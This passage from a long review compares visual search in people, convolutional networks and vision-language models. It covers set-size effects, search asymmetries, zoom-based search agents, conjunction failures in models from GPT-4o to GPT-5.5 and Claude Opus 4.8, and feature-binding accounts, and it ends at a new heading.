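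- **Every set size with and without a target.** The experimenter can then calculate d′ and c at each set size.
- **A feature control.** A search for a unique colour, with the same number of items, shows whether more items cause difficulty even when the target should pop out.
- **A resolution control.** Blurring or resizing the same arrangements shows whether the model can make out the items.
- **A prediction stated beforehand.** For example, d′ in the conjunction search will fall between 4 and 32 items, while d′ in the feature search will not. The experimenter should also say how large a fall would count.

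Wick used 25 trials for each combination of task, set size and target presence, and considered this enough to show the direction of an effect but not its exact size. With 25 trials, the margin of error at 50 per cent accuracy is about 20 percentage points either way. One false alarm instead of none lowers d′ by about 0.5 after the usual correction for perfect scores, almost as much as the difference between models A and B. An experimenter needs about 430 trials at each of the two set sizes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent.

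Each condition should have 430 different images. Zhang and colleagues queried each image ten times with slightly different punctuation, which shows how stable the answers are but doesn't add new displays. Two tasks, four set sizes, and displays with and without a target bring the total to 6,880 images. A model can search all of them, while the work can be divided among human participants.

### From similar curves to similar mechanisms

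Even if a model's curve matches the human one in such an experiment, the displays may be the cause. Any observer with noisy vision will do worse when the distractors are varied or resemble the target. A correlation across a few averages is especially weak evidence. Wick found a correlation of 0.73 between human response times and GPT-5.5's token counts, using 16 averages, half from feature search and half from conjunction search. If conjunction search is harder for both observers, that alone could produce a sizeable correlation.

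De Varda and colleagues argue that the match between tokens and response times shows a similarity in what problems demand of people and models, not in the steps each takes. According to MIT News, de Varda and Evelina Fedorenko still want to know whether models represent information the way the brain does. In visual search, several mechanisms can explain the human slopes, so a model with the same slope could share any of them or none.

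To infer that people and models share a mechanism, researchers would need tests where the candidate mechanisms would produce different results. For instance, they could add only blue distractors to a search for a yellow square. This should have almost no effect on an observer that can restrict its search to yellow items, but one that has to process everything should get worse. Researchers could also check whether people and models make the same mistakes on the same images, after accounting for set size and task.

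Researchers can also change the mechanism itself when the observer is a machine. Laubrock copied internal states from one version of a language model into another to find where a change in its judgements arose. A similar experiment on visual search could swap the internal states that seem to carry the colours of two items. If the model uses those states to bind colour to shape, it should then report a combination that isn't in the image, such as a yellow square.

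## Networks trained to search and networks that move their gaze

Researchers can control everything a network has seen before an experiment, which they can't do with a person. They can train two copies of a network on different images, give both the same search displays, and see whether extra distractors worsen one copy's performance more than the other's. Most such work before 2025 used convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole image, layer after layer. Early layers therefore respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to more complex shapes.

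### One architecture, different training

Human vision has adapted to natural scenes, which look nothing like a few coloured bars on a black background. Nicholson and Prinz (2022), in *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?*, tested whether this mismatch could produce some of the set-size effects that psychologists attribute to attention. They took four networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They left the feature-extracting layers unchanged and retrained only the final layers to answer "present" or "absent" in the three standard searches.

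One of the networks, VGG16, was right 99.5 per cent of the time with one item, 97.1 with two, 89.8 with four and 79.3 with eight. Under the maximum rule, an observer with the same single-item accuracy and unlimited capacity would still be almost 99 per cent correct with eight items, while one that shared a fixed capacity among the items would fall to about 68. VGG16 lies between the two. The comparison is rough, because the rule assumes random noise but the network always gives the same answer to the same display. For networks first trained on photographs or faces, the order of difficulty of the three searches was also much the same as it is for people.

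Nicholson and Prinz then trained the same architectures from scratch on search displays only. Almost all of these networks were close to perfect at every set size, so the architecture alone doesn't cause the loss of accuracy. Retraining only the final layers doesn't cause it either, because networks that first learned to tell the types of search display apart were also nearly perfect after the same partial retraining.

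The perfect scores came from very narrow tuning. In another test, the target's colour changed in small steps from the distractors' green to red. Networks trained only on search displays jumped from chance to near-perfect accuracy, while those trained on photographs improved gradually, as people usually do in such tests.

To test whether the displays' unfamiliar appearance fully explained the drop in accuracy as set size grew, Nicholson and Prinz had the ImageNet networks search a second set of photographs for people, chairs, dogs, cars or cats. They used the number of labelled objects in each picture, from one to five, as its set size. Accuracy fell with set size for people, chairs and cars, stayed level for dogs and rose slightly for cats. The slopes did not differ significantly from those for the simplified displays. The networks therefore did not reproduce the human pattern, in which search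 is much more efficient in natural scenes than in laboratory displays.

Nicholson and Prinz concluded that the mismatch might contribute to people's difficulties with laboratory displays but could not by itself explain the networks' results. They had only about 6,000 photographs for the retraining, compared with at least 38,400 search displays, and the shortage of examples could have caused some of the errors. Objects are probably also smaller in photographs that contain more of them, which would make the target harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to the number of distractors.

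### Choosing the next place to look

These networks produce their output in a single pass, so they have no equivalent of an eye movement. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *Finding any Waldo with zero-shot invariant and efficient visual search*, had already used VGG16 to build a model that looks at one place after another. "Zero-shot" means the model had no training on the search task or its targets.

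The model processes a picture of the target and stores the resulting high-level features as a template. It then processes the search image and compares the template with the features at every location. The result is a priority map based only on resemblance to the target. If the target isn't at the highest point, the model sets that location to zero so that it never returns there (inhibition of return), and moves to the next highest point.

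The number of fixations therefore depends on how many distractors score higher than the target. If each of the N − 1 distractors has a probability q of doing so, the average is

fixations = 1 + q(N − 1)

With perfect guidance, q is 0 and the model finds the target at once, however many distractors there are. With no guidance, q is one half and the average number of fixations is (N + 1)/2, the same as in serial self-terminating search. Between these extremes, each added item raises the average by q, provided that new distractors resemble the target as much as the old ones. As in Guided Search, a single mechanism can produce anything from pop-out to serial search.

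Zhang and colleagues tested the model and 15 people on each of three tasks. The first was to find an object of a given category among six in a ring, the second to find an object in a natural scene, and the third to find Waldo, the character hidden in crowded cartoon drawings.

| Task | Average fixations, people | Average fixations, model |
|---|---|---|
| Six objects in a ring | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Natural scenes | 6.2 | 8.3 |
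| Waldo drawings | 21.1 | 29.0 |

An unguided search of the ring would take 3.5 fixations on average, so the model's 2.8 implies that a given distractor outscored the target about 36 per cent of the time. The guidance was modest, but the target in the display was a different example of its category, shown at a different angle. A version that matched raw pixels did poorly.

The model and people had similar averages but differed in some ways. People failed to find the target within 20 seconds in 16 per cent of the scenes and 27 per cent of the Waldo drawings, partly because they returned to places they had already checked. The model keeps a permanent record of the locations it has checked, so it always finds the target eventually. It also relies on a separate routine, which has the target's position, to determine whether it has reached the target. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model a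 more human memory for visited places, its results moved closer to people's. Its eye movements were still too large, averaging 16.8 degrees in natural scenes compared with 7.6 for people, until the researchers imposed the human range of sizes.

### Search asymmetries and the direction of light

The 2018 model processed the whole image at the same resolution. *Visual Search Asymmetry* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced its successor, eccNET, which has something like peripheral vision. It averages features over areas that grow with distance from the point of gaze, at a rate based on measurements from the visual cortex of macaques. It also recalculates the priority map after every fixation and compares the image with the target at three levels of the network instead of one.

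Gupta and colleagues tested eccNET on six published experiments in which people had found one of two related searches easier. Those experiments had measured response times, so they converted the number of fixations N with a line fitted to new eye-tracking data:

response time = 376 + 252 × N milliseconds

They summarised each asymmetry as (H − E)/(H + E), where H is the slope of the search that people find harder and E is the slope of the one they find easier. Treisman and Souther's slopes of 19.7 milliseconds per item for finding a circle without a line and 4.0 for finding a circle with one give 0.66. A negative value means the model's asymmetry is the reverse of people's.

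eccNET matched the direction of the human search asymmetry in five of the six experiments. Like people, it found a curved line among straight ones more easily than the reverse, although it had never been trained on search or on such displays. It failed with a tilted line among identical vertical ones, which people find slightly easier than the reverse. Its absolute response times often didn't match people's. The asymmetries were weaker without the blurred periphery, and a version built on a different recognition network got four of the six right, so the architecture has some influence.

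The retraining test used discs shaded from light to dark. People easily find a disc shaded from top to bottom among discs shaded the opposite way, but search more slowly when the shading runs from side to side. A common explanation is that light usually comes from above. The two displays differ only by a quarter turn, so they avoid Rosenholtz's objection that an asymmetry may come from displays that are not equivalent.

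Gupta and colleagues rotated the ImageNet photographs by 90 degrees, so that the light came from the side, and retrained the network from scratch, which reversed the asymmetry. The new network could still classify photographs, with 66.7 per cent accuracy compared with about 72 per cent for the original. Training on handwritten digits, which contain no lighting, removed the asymmetry and made the search much slower.

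In another test, a fisheye distortion of the training photographs turned many straight lines into curves. This reversed the asymmetry between curved and straight lines but no others. Each of the two changes affected the expected asymmetry, which is good evidence that image statistics can produce search asymmetries. However, the account is incomplete. Adding straight lines to the photographs should have strengthened the curve asymmetry, but its direction stayed the same, and training on photographs of places changed only some asymmetries.

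Jain's (2025) master's thesis, *Exploring a Specialized Eccentricity-Based Deep Neural Network Model to Simulate Visual Search*, used eccNET to model people who had gained sight through cataract surgery. When the model searched for a tilted bar, the number of distractors affected it only if their orientation was within 15 degrees of the target's. Jain also reran the original experiments, including the one that eccNET had failed. In that experiment, the published model had searched efficiently for a vertical line and slowly for a tilted one, but Jain's run was slow for both. Jain had changed no settings and could not explain the difference, so at least that result may depend on details of the software.

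Duncan and Humphreys's theory depends on similarity but does not explain how to measure it, and other researchers have used convolutional networks to do so. In *Visual search and real-image similarity*, Petilli, Rodio and colleagues (2024) compared the patterns of activity that photographs produced in a network, and had 40 people search among the same photographs. People's performance varied with similarity as the theory predicts. Similarity to the target predicted performance best in the network's final layers, and similarity among distractors did so in its intermediate layers. A network trained only to name objects can therefore help predict which searches people will find hard.

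### Cropping and zooming

Researchers returned to eye movements because many vision-language models shrink large photographs before processing them, which makes small objects unrecognisable. *V∗* (Wu and Xie, 2023) describes a system that searches for the missing details. A language model first lists the objects that are needed to answer a question but aren't clear in the image. A second model looks for each one and, if its confidence in a match is low, produces a heat map of promising areas. If nothing in the heat map stands out, the system predicts where such an object is likely to be and searches there. It then cuts the image into quarters, examines the most promising one first, and repeats the process on smaller and smaller pieces. The design copies two sources of guidance from human search, the target's features and the layout of the scene.

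Wu and Xie tested the system on questions about small details in 191 large photographs. It answered 75 per cent correctly, compared with 45 for a version without search, 55 for OpenAI's GPT-4V and 99 for people. It reached its targets in 4.65 steps on average, while the best unguided method took 6.62. On another set of photographs, they replaced the system's heat map with one made from recorded human fixations. The system then needed 2.5 to 2.7 steps, only slightly fewer than the 2.8 it needed with its own map. Those averages include only successful searches. A step covers a large piece of the image, so it is not equivalent to a human fixation.

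Later systems use a single model that decides when to zoom. The model gives the corners of a box, and a tool returns an enlarged view of that area. According to *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), this zoom tool is among the most widely adopted tools in recent vision research. In *ViRA* (2026), the tool always cuts from the original photograph, so the model can zoom into an earlier crop without losing detail. Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and receives a reward for correct answers.

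Like people in large displays, these models may stop looking too soon. Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, found that giving up or answering without enough evidence accounted for 75 per cent of one model's failures and 85 per cent of another's. They changed the training so that, after a wrong answer, the model had to inspect another region with its earlier views still available. It also learned to judge whether to accept an answer or keep looking. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the hardest photographs in their test:

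| Version, all with a zoom tool | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 50.0% |
| The same, forced to use every available turn | 52.8% |
| Training to persist | 66.0% |

Forcing the ordinary model to keep looking barely helped, so the gain did not come from extra looks alone. After the new training, the model more often identified a crop as useless and tried another part of the image. Zooming also helped Anthropic's Sonnet 5, a much larger model, which answered 26.4 per cent of these questions correctly without tools and 60.4 per cent with the zoom tool. The best systems that Sarch and colleagues tested now score about 94 per cent on Wu and Xie's photographs.

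These systems inspect regions one after another because their designers gave them a tool that returns one region at a time. Needing more steps for a more cluttered photograph is therefore not evidence for or against a serial process for joining colour to shape. The systems need each step because their resolution is poor, so the closer human parallel is Hulleman and Olivers's account of search by eye movements. The tests also don't provide a search slope. The harder photographs in Sarch and colleagues' test have more distractors, but they are also larger and contain relatively smaller targets.

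### Checking regions in turn or all at once

A network can also check many regions at once. Nicholson and Prinz used the ImageNet-trained VGG16 in an object detector, which proposes regions that might contain an object and classifies each one. With 1,000 proposed regions, it found every target at every set size up to eight. Accuracy dropped noticeably, to 98.5 per cent with eight items, only when they allowed far fewer regions and applied much stricter criteria. The scoring did not penalise false detections, so the detector appears more accurate than it would if it had to answer "present" or "absent".

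Even so, the result differs greatly from the 79 per cent for the same network used as a classifier. The classifier had to give one answer for the whole display, using features it had learned for a different purpose. The detector could give a separate answer for each region, and the classifiers trained only on search displays could learn features suited to them. The set-size effect in these networks therefore seems to arise mainly because what a network has learned doesn't match what the task requires. Architecture also matters, since a model with a blurred periphery or a small input image has to sample the display more than once.

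The effects of training data and task are still hard to separate, because Nicholson and Prinz did not let the feature layers learn from the search displays after training on photographs. If those layers could adapt and the drop in performance disappeared, the limit would lie in the old features rather than in a lasting effect of learning from photographs. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants eventually searched for practised letters in parallel, so a network that can also keep learning would be a fairer comparison with people.

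## How vision-language models perform as items are added

Nicholson and Prinz's networks lost accuracy in larger displays if they had learned their features from photographs, and lost almost none if they had learned from search displays alone. Vision-language models are more like the first group, because they learn from huge collections of images and text and are then tested on a few dozen coloured letters, usually without further training. Four studies published between 2024 and 2026 measured how their performance changes as items are added. Models improved so much over those years that the failures in the earliest study no longer describe the best systems.

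### Perfect colour search, failing conjunctions

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four leading models of the time. In the feature search, the models had to say whether there was a green circle among 4 to 50 red ones. In the conjunction search, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts. A second version of each search used computer-rendered spheres and cubes. Each of the four sets had 1,000 images, half with a target.

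All four models were always correct in the feature search, regardless of the number of distractors. In the conjunction search, they were correct about 90 per cent of the time with five objects, and accuracy dropped substantially as more objects were added. The pattern was the same for the letters and the rendered objects.

Campbell and colleagues compared this with how people perform when they have to answer too quickly to attend to the items one by one, but they collected no human search data. The comparison is also awkward because the prompt told the models to describe every shape and its colour before answering, which is closer to an untimed search, where people make few mistakes. Some errors may also have arisen in the written description, for instance if a model left the one green L out of a list of 50 letters.

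Another weakness of the letter version is that an L and a T consist of the same two strokes, so a model that couldn't tell small Ls from small Ts would do badly even if it had no trouble binding colour to shape. A search for a green L among green Ts would have separated the two problems. The spheres and cubes are better evidence because their outlines differ more. Campbell and colleagues did avoid a common flaw by choosing each distractor's type at random, so a model could learn little from counting the green items.

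### Digits under a time limit

Burden and colleagues added the missing search, in which all the items have the same colour, and a human sample. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B with up to 99 distractors. They also tested 90 people, 30 on each of three tasks. Models and people had to identify which quarter of the image contained the target, so guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

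The main task was to find a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s, with every digit rotated by a random angle. In one version the target had a unique colour. In another, all the digits were the same colour. Burden and colleagues call this a "shape conjunctive" search, but it is a spatial-configuration search. In the last version, only the combination of colour and digit identified the target, such as a red 2 among red 5s and blue 2s. Averaging the models' accuracy over the four quarters gives these percentages:

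| Search | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique colour | 98 | 85 | 68 | 55 |
| All digits the same colour | 64 | 56 | 59 | 42 |
| Combination of colour and digit | 69 | 41 | 37 | 31 |

When the target had a unique colour, GPT-4o's accuracy did not change with the number of distractors (correlation 0.02). It fell in the other two searches, with correlations of −0.27 and −0.24. These correlations look small because they relate the number of distractors to single right or wrong answers, which vary a great deal. People also showed no reliable decline for a unique colour and clear declines in the other two searches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got slightly worse with more distractors even when the target had a unique colour. Llama's accuracy in that search was flat, but it was only 55 per cent, which hardly counts as pop-out.

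The averages probably overstate how well people did relative to the models. Half of the people's displays had 16 distractors or fewer, while the models searched displays across the whole range from 0 to 99. People also had more information, because they read instructions such as "Find the red 2" in every version. The prompts gave the models the target's colour only when they needed it to tell the target from the distractors, so GPT-4o found the oddly coloured digit without knowing its colour in advance.

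The last two rows of the table show that people did slightly better when the digits came in two colours than when they were all the same colour, presumably because they could ignore digits of the wrong colour. All three models did much worse with two colours, apparently because colour was one more property to match.

GPT-4o behaved more like people when searching for the largest circle among up to 49 others. Its accuracy was 83 per cent when the target was much larger than the rest, 72 per cent when it was moderately larger and 43 per cent when it was slightly larger. Human accuracy was 96, 88 and 59 per cent respectively. For both, adding circles had little effect on accuracy when the size difference was large but lowered it when the difference was small.

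The third task was to find a shaded sphere lit from the opposite direction to the others. People found it 91 per cent of the time when the light came from below, 81 per cent when it came from above and about 65 per cent when it came from the side. GPT-4o's accuracy was 73 per cent for light from below, 55 per cent from above and about 40 per cent from the side. Gupta and colleagues had reversed a similar asymmetry in a smaller network by rotating its training photographs, so GPT-4o may also have learned its asymmetry from photographs. OpenAI has not published the training images, so nobody outside the company can test this in the same way.

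### Training a model to search

Burden and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o, continuing its training on 10, 100 or 1,000 examples of the search in which all the digits were the same colour. Each example paired an image with the correct quarter. Average accuracy rose from about 57 per cent to 67, 80 and 83 per cent, respectively. All three results are higher than the 64 per cent that people achieved in three seconds.

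The training images had at most 49 distractors, but accuracy also improved with 50 to 99, so the model had not just memorised what displays of a certain size look like. It also improved a little at finding a T among Ls. It did not improve at finding a combination of colour and digit, which suggests it had learned something about the arrangement of strokes but nothing about binding colour to shape.

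Some of the gain came from better answering habits. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o found only 30 per cent of the targets in the top-left quarter, which it rarely chose, and about 4 per cent of its answers named a quarter that didn't exist. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, it found 89 per cent of the top-left targets and gave no invalid answers. Neither fault requires a limit on how many items the model can process, so search itself improved less than the scores did.

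The form of the training examples also affects what a model learns. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 displays of 50 coloured letters. They trained one copy to answer immediately whether the target was there, and another to write down positions, letters and colours item by item before answering.

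Both copies of the model were almost perfect when the display had a single target. Haputhanthri and colleagues then tested them on displays with 2 to 50 targets, which should be easier because there are more chances to find one. Only the copy that listed the items stayed accurate. The other had apparently learned some regularity of single-target displays instead of how to look for the target. Burden and colleagues' examples, like that copy's, contained only the final answer, so their gains might disappear in a similar test. Every display in Haputhanthri and colleagues' study had 50 letters, so the study provides no search slope.

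### The same images for 1,250 people

Zhang and colleagues at Delft University of Technology made the closest comparison between people and models. The target was always a solid yellow square, or a solid yellow cube in a rendered scene. The nine sets of distractors ranged from blue circles, which differ from the target in colour and shape, to a mixture of blue squares, yellow circles and textured yellow squares. Each of the 1,250 people did 126 trials with either the flat or the rendered images, and each image stayed on the screen until they answered.

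The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B, all small Google models that could not reason before answering. When the target had a unique colour, people's response times were nearly flat up to 256 items and the models made errors on fewer than 5 per cent of trials. In the conjunction searches, people slowed down and the models made more errors. With the most varied distractors, the models' error rates reached 40 to 50 per cent in the largest displays, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

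Zhang and colleagues ranked the 18 searches (nine flat and nine rendered) by difficulty and compared the rankings for people and models. Model error rates had a correlation of 0.82 with human error rates and 0.91 with human response times. Response times are the fairer comparison because people, unlike the models, could take longer to avoid mistakes. Both correlations show that much the same searches were hard for people and models. They show little about the effect of adding items, because Zhang and colleagues first averaged each search over all seven set sizes. With only the 256-item displays, the correlations were 0.87 for human error rates and 0.88 for response times.

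The averages also combine displays with and without a target, which hides the models' most unusual behaviour. With 256 items, their errors were very uneven:

| Distractors | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow circles and blue squares | 9% or less | Over 50% |
| Yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles | Few | Many |
| Textured yellow squares | About 50% | Almost none |
| Yellow circles, blue squares and textured yellow cubes, in rendered scenes | Up to 79% | Almost none |

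People were slower but more accurate when the target was absent, which is consistent with looking until they were fairly sure. The models instead tended to answer "present" with some distractors and "absent" with others. A failure of binding could explain the first two rows, because a model that registered yellow and square but not which items had them would find both features in every display and answer "present". The other two rows need a different explanation. Both include textured squares or cubes, so the models may have been unsure which surfaces counted as solid.

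The false alarms in the first row are also less clear evidence of limited capacity than they seem. The maximum rule, in which each item adds another chance of mistaking a distractor for the target, can produce them by itself. If an observer with unlimited capacity has a d′ of 3.7 for a single item and never changes its cut-off for reporting a target, 256 items will produce false alarms on about 50 per cent of target-absent trials and misses on about 9 per cent of target-present trials. The false alarms are this frequent because the observer doesn't become more cautious in larger displays, whereas people seem to. This account can be tested, because the same observer would miss about 18 per cent of the targets in displays of four.

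Adding blue circles to the basic conjunction search made it easier for people and harder for the models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people searched only the yellow items, as Egeth and colleagues' students had searched only the Os. A 128-item display with a target had 65 yellow items without the blue circles and 43 with them, so people searching only the yellow items would have had a third fewer to check. Burden and colleagues had found much the same difference using digits, with other models and other images, which makes it one of the better supported contrasts between people and models of that generation.

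People did best when the target was near the centre of the screen, where their eyes started, and somewhat worse when it was on the left. The models' errors hardly depended on the target's position, so weak vision away from a central point can't explain their difficulty with large displays. The three models Zhang and colleagues tested in August 2025 were all small and from one company, so the results don't show how a larger model, or one that can reason, would have done with the same images.

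### Models that reason before they answer

Wick tested newer and larger models, though only with 4 to 32 letters. The target was a red T, with black Ts as distractors in the feature search and a mixture of red Ls and black Ts in the conjunction search. Every model was perfect in the feature search. The conjunction search separated them:

| Model | Accuracy with 32 letters |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
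| o4-mini, with reasoning | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with optional reasoning | 98% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 98% |

Each figure comes from 50 displays, so a score of 98 per cent means one mistake, and the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 90 to almost 100 per cent. The two versions of Sonnet differ by four answers, which could easily be chance. The gap between GPT-4o and the newest models is far too large to be chance.

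GPT-4o must have scored its 50 per cent by answering "no" to almost every display of 32 letters, not by guessing. Wick reports hardly any false alarms, and a model that gets every target-absent display right can score 50 per cent overall only by missing every target. By the same reasoning, o4-mini found about two targets in 25. In the 2010 data, people missed at most about 5 per cent of conjunction targets.

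GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 were accurate, but in the conjunction search they used more reasoning tokens as letters were added. When the target was present, each extra letter added 4.98 tokens for GPT-5.5 and 2.76 for Sonnet. In the feature search, token use barely rose with the number of letters. People's response times show a similar contrast between the two searches.

Opus 4.8 is the exception. It adjusts how much it reasons and typically used about five tokens, yet it was as accurate as GPT-5.5. A model can evidently do a conjunction search among 32 letters, where GPT-4o failed, without working through the letters in writing. None of these studies tested Opus 4.8 with the 100 or 256 items at which earlier models failed, so it may have a limit above 32.

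Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still found the target among 16 or 32 letters, even when the images were so blurred that each letter was a smear a few pixels wide. But Wick's evidence that the extra tokens reflect search, rather than the difficulty of reading small letters, comes only from GPT-5.5, because Opus used too few tokens to show a pattern.

### Present and absent targets

People usually have steeper slopes when the target is absent. Wick reports that the models reversed this order and suggests that they did not carry out the patient sweep that people do before answering "no". The table compares the slopes from two of Wick's experiments with human slopes from the 2010 dataset:

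| Observer and search | Target present | Target absent | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, colour and orientation | 9.2 ms per item | 25.7 ms per item | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5, colour and letter | 4.98 tokens per item | 2.94 tokens per item | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, colour and letter | 0.90 tokens per item | 0.07 tokens per item | 0.1 |
| People, 2 among 5s | 43 ms per item | 95 ms per item | 2.2 |
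| GPT-5.5, T among Ls | 3.8 tokens per item | 12.5 tokens per item | 3.3 |

The reversal is real for the conjunction search, at least for GPT-5.5. Opus used so few tokens that its slopes mean little. But when all the letters were black and GPT-5.5 had to find a T among Ls, its slope was more than three times as steep without a target as with one. People's slopes are also steeper without a target, though their ratio is a little lower. With 32 letters and no T, GPT-5.5 used 422 tokens on average, compared with about 80 for four letters.

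Wick's summary nevertheless lists the order as reversed, and Zhang and colleagues cite the reversal as a sign that such patterns occur in many kinds of model. The T-among-L result contradicts any general claim of a reversal. Wick's milder explanation is that the model keeps working to confirm a target it has found but stops early when it has found none. This might describe the conjunction search, but the same model did the opposite when colour was no help.

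It also seems unlikely that GPT-5.5 searched only the red letters. If it had ignored the other half of the letters, as in Guided Search, its slopes should have been half those of the search without colour, or about 1.9 tokens per item with the target present and 6.3 with it absent. The measured slope was much steeper than this with the target present (4.98) and much shallower with it absent (2.94). This is only a rough test because the displays differed in other ways, but it gives no sign of the guidance by colour that makes many human conjunction searches fast.

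The comparison with humans is also loose. The people in the 2010 experiment searched coloured bars, while the models searched letters in displays of 4, 8, 16 and 32. To correlate tokens with response times, Wick matched the displays by rank, so the largest human display, with 18 bars, was paired with the 32-letter display. An L also resembles a T more than a horizontal bar resembles a vertical one. People would probably have a steeper slope with Wick's letters, but nobody has measured it.

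### Tilted bars and counting

Wick also tested a search asymmetry. People find a tilted bar among vertical ones more easily than a vertical bar among tilted ones. The models had the most trouble when every bar was vertical and the question was whether one was tilted. GPT-5.5 was always right, but it typically used 241 tokens on these displays, compared with 69 when every bar was tilted and the question was whether one was vertical. Opus 4.8 hardly reasoned and was right on only 51 of 100 all-vertical displays, reporting a tilted bar that wasn't there on the other 49. It was right on 96 of 100 all-tilted displays.

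The model failed here even though it easily found a red T among 31 other letters, so accuracy in one search doesn't guarantee accuracy in another that people find easier. The cause is uncertain because the wording of the question changed along with the display. eccNET, the model with blurred peripheral vision, also failed to reproduce the human result with tilted and vertical lines, so this asymmetry may depend on something about human vision that several kinds of network lack.

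In the counting experiment, each display had one to four black Ts among black Ls, with up to 32 letters in all. Opus counted correctly on 96.7 per cent of trials and GPT-5.5 on 99.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 used more tokens as the numbers of Ts and letters grew, exceeding a thousand in the most crowded displays. Wick contrasts the models with people, who often overlook a second target after finding a first, for example when screening baggage or reading X-rays.

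The claim that the models stayed accurate where people would lose count is too strong, because there were no human participants and people with unlimited time could probably count four Ts. Four is also a small number for models. In a simpler counting task without distractors, the 2024 models that Campbell and colleagues tested were very accurate with up to five objects, and their accuracy dropped sharply starting at six. Testing whether newer models have overcome that limit would require more targets than Wick used.

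### What is known about newer models

The newest models tested in the four set-size studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both in Wick's study. Other tests from 2026 use more complicated images, and some include later models. They don't provide search slopes, but they show how little we can conclude from near-perfect accuracy with 32 clear letters.

In *Four Tokens to Find Waldo*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on pointing to Waldo in crowded drawings, where he usually takes up at most a thousandth of the picture. Opus 4.8 succeeded 37.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 35.8 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.4 per cent, even though all three could zoom in. These failures may be mostly due to lost detail. A smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, never found Waldo from the whole picture alone. It succeeded 53 per cent of the time when Wang and colleagues had it choose all the promising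 regions at once, inspect an enlarged view of each in parallel and then combine the findings. They trained only four short inputs that trigger this procedure and left the model unchanged.

In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), Zhang, Tao and colleagues gave models 85 realistic images that require repeated looking, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting the outlines that appear only once among many duplicates. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6 per cent and Claude Fable 5, a later model than Opus 4.8, scored 3.5 per cent. Agents that could write and run their own image-processing programs did better, scoring 24.7 to 50.6 per cent. The overall gap between people and models is large, but the results for single tasks are very uncertain because each of the 17 tasks had only five images.

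OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the newest model with published results of this kind. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports scores of 27.5 for counting and 65.4 for colour perception, compared with 10.7 and 37.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gains are large, but a single score for each skill doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would still find a red T if the display grew from 32 letters to 256.

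## Why vision-language models confuse objects that share features

GPT-4o could find an item with a unique colour in any display but missed most conjunction targets in large ones. Feature integration theory offers a possible explanation. If a system codes colours and shapes separately, objects that share features will interfere with one another unless something keeps each object's features together. Researchers can look for this interference inside a model by measuring and changing its internal states, which they can't do nearly as precisely in people.

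### Compositional and conjunctive codes

A compositional code represents an object with units that other objects also use. A red square activates one unit for red and another for square. A conjunctive code has a separate unit for every combination, such as one for red squares only. The table shows which units would be active for two different scenes:

| Code | Red square and blue circle | Blue square and red circle |
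|---|---|---|
| Compositional | red, blue, square, circle | red, blue, square, circle |
| Conjunctive | red square, blue circle | blue square, red circle |

The compositional code is the same for both scenes, which causes the binding problem. The conjunctive code avoids this problem but needs far more units.

A conjunctive code also generalises badly, because objects that share a feature have no units in common. Suppose a network has learned to treat red squares as a warning and then encounters its first red star. In a compositional code, both objects share the unit for red, so what the network learned about red squares can carry over to the star.

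Campbell and colleagues argue that large models develop compositional codes because their training data is so varied, and that binding errors result. They also treat the errors as evidence for compositional codes, since a conjunctive code would not produce them. The errors are weaker evidence than this suggests, because a model that resolves small shapes poorly, or loses its place in a long list, can also pair a colour with the wrong shape.

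### Feature triplets

If shared features cause the errors, a scene whose objects share more features should be harder to describe. Campbell and colleagues measured this overlap by counting feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because the first two are both green and the last two are both triangles. Recombining their features could produce a yellow X that isn't in the scene, much like the illusory conjunctions people report.

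Campbell and colleagues asked GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 rendered objects. They counted the changes needed to correct each list. The models made more errors in scenes with more objects and in scenes with more triplets, which are sets of three objects where one shares its colour with the second and its shape with the third.

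However, the triplet count is only a rough measure of the risk of false combinations. Adding a real yellow X to the example raises the count from one to four, since any three of the four objects form a triplet. But the scene then contains every combination of the two colours and two shapes, so recombining them can't produce a new one. A red square and a blue circle contain no triplet, but exchanging their colours produces two false objects. The count of changes also includes objects that a model left out or listed twice. The result is good evidence that shared features make scenes harder to describe, but weaker evidence that the errors are illusory conjunctions.

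In the same study's counting test, models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Swapping the colours of identical objects changes nothing, so the models must have had a broader difficulty keeping track of which objects they had counted.

### What the internal codes contain

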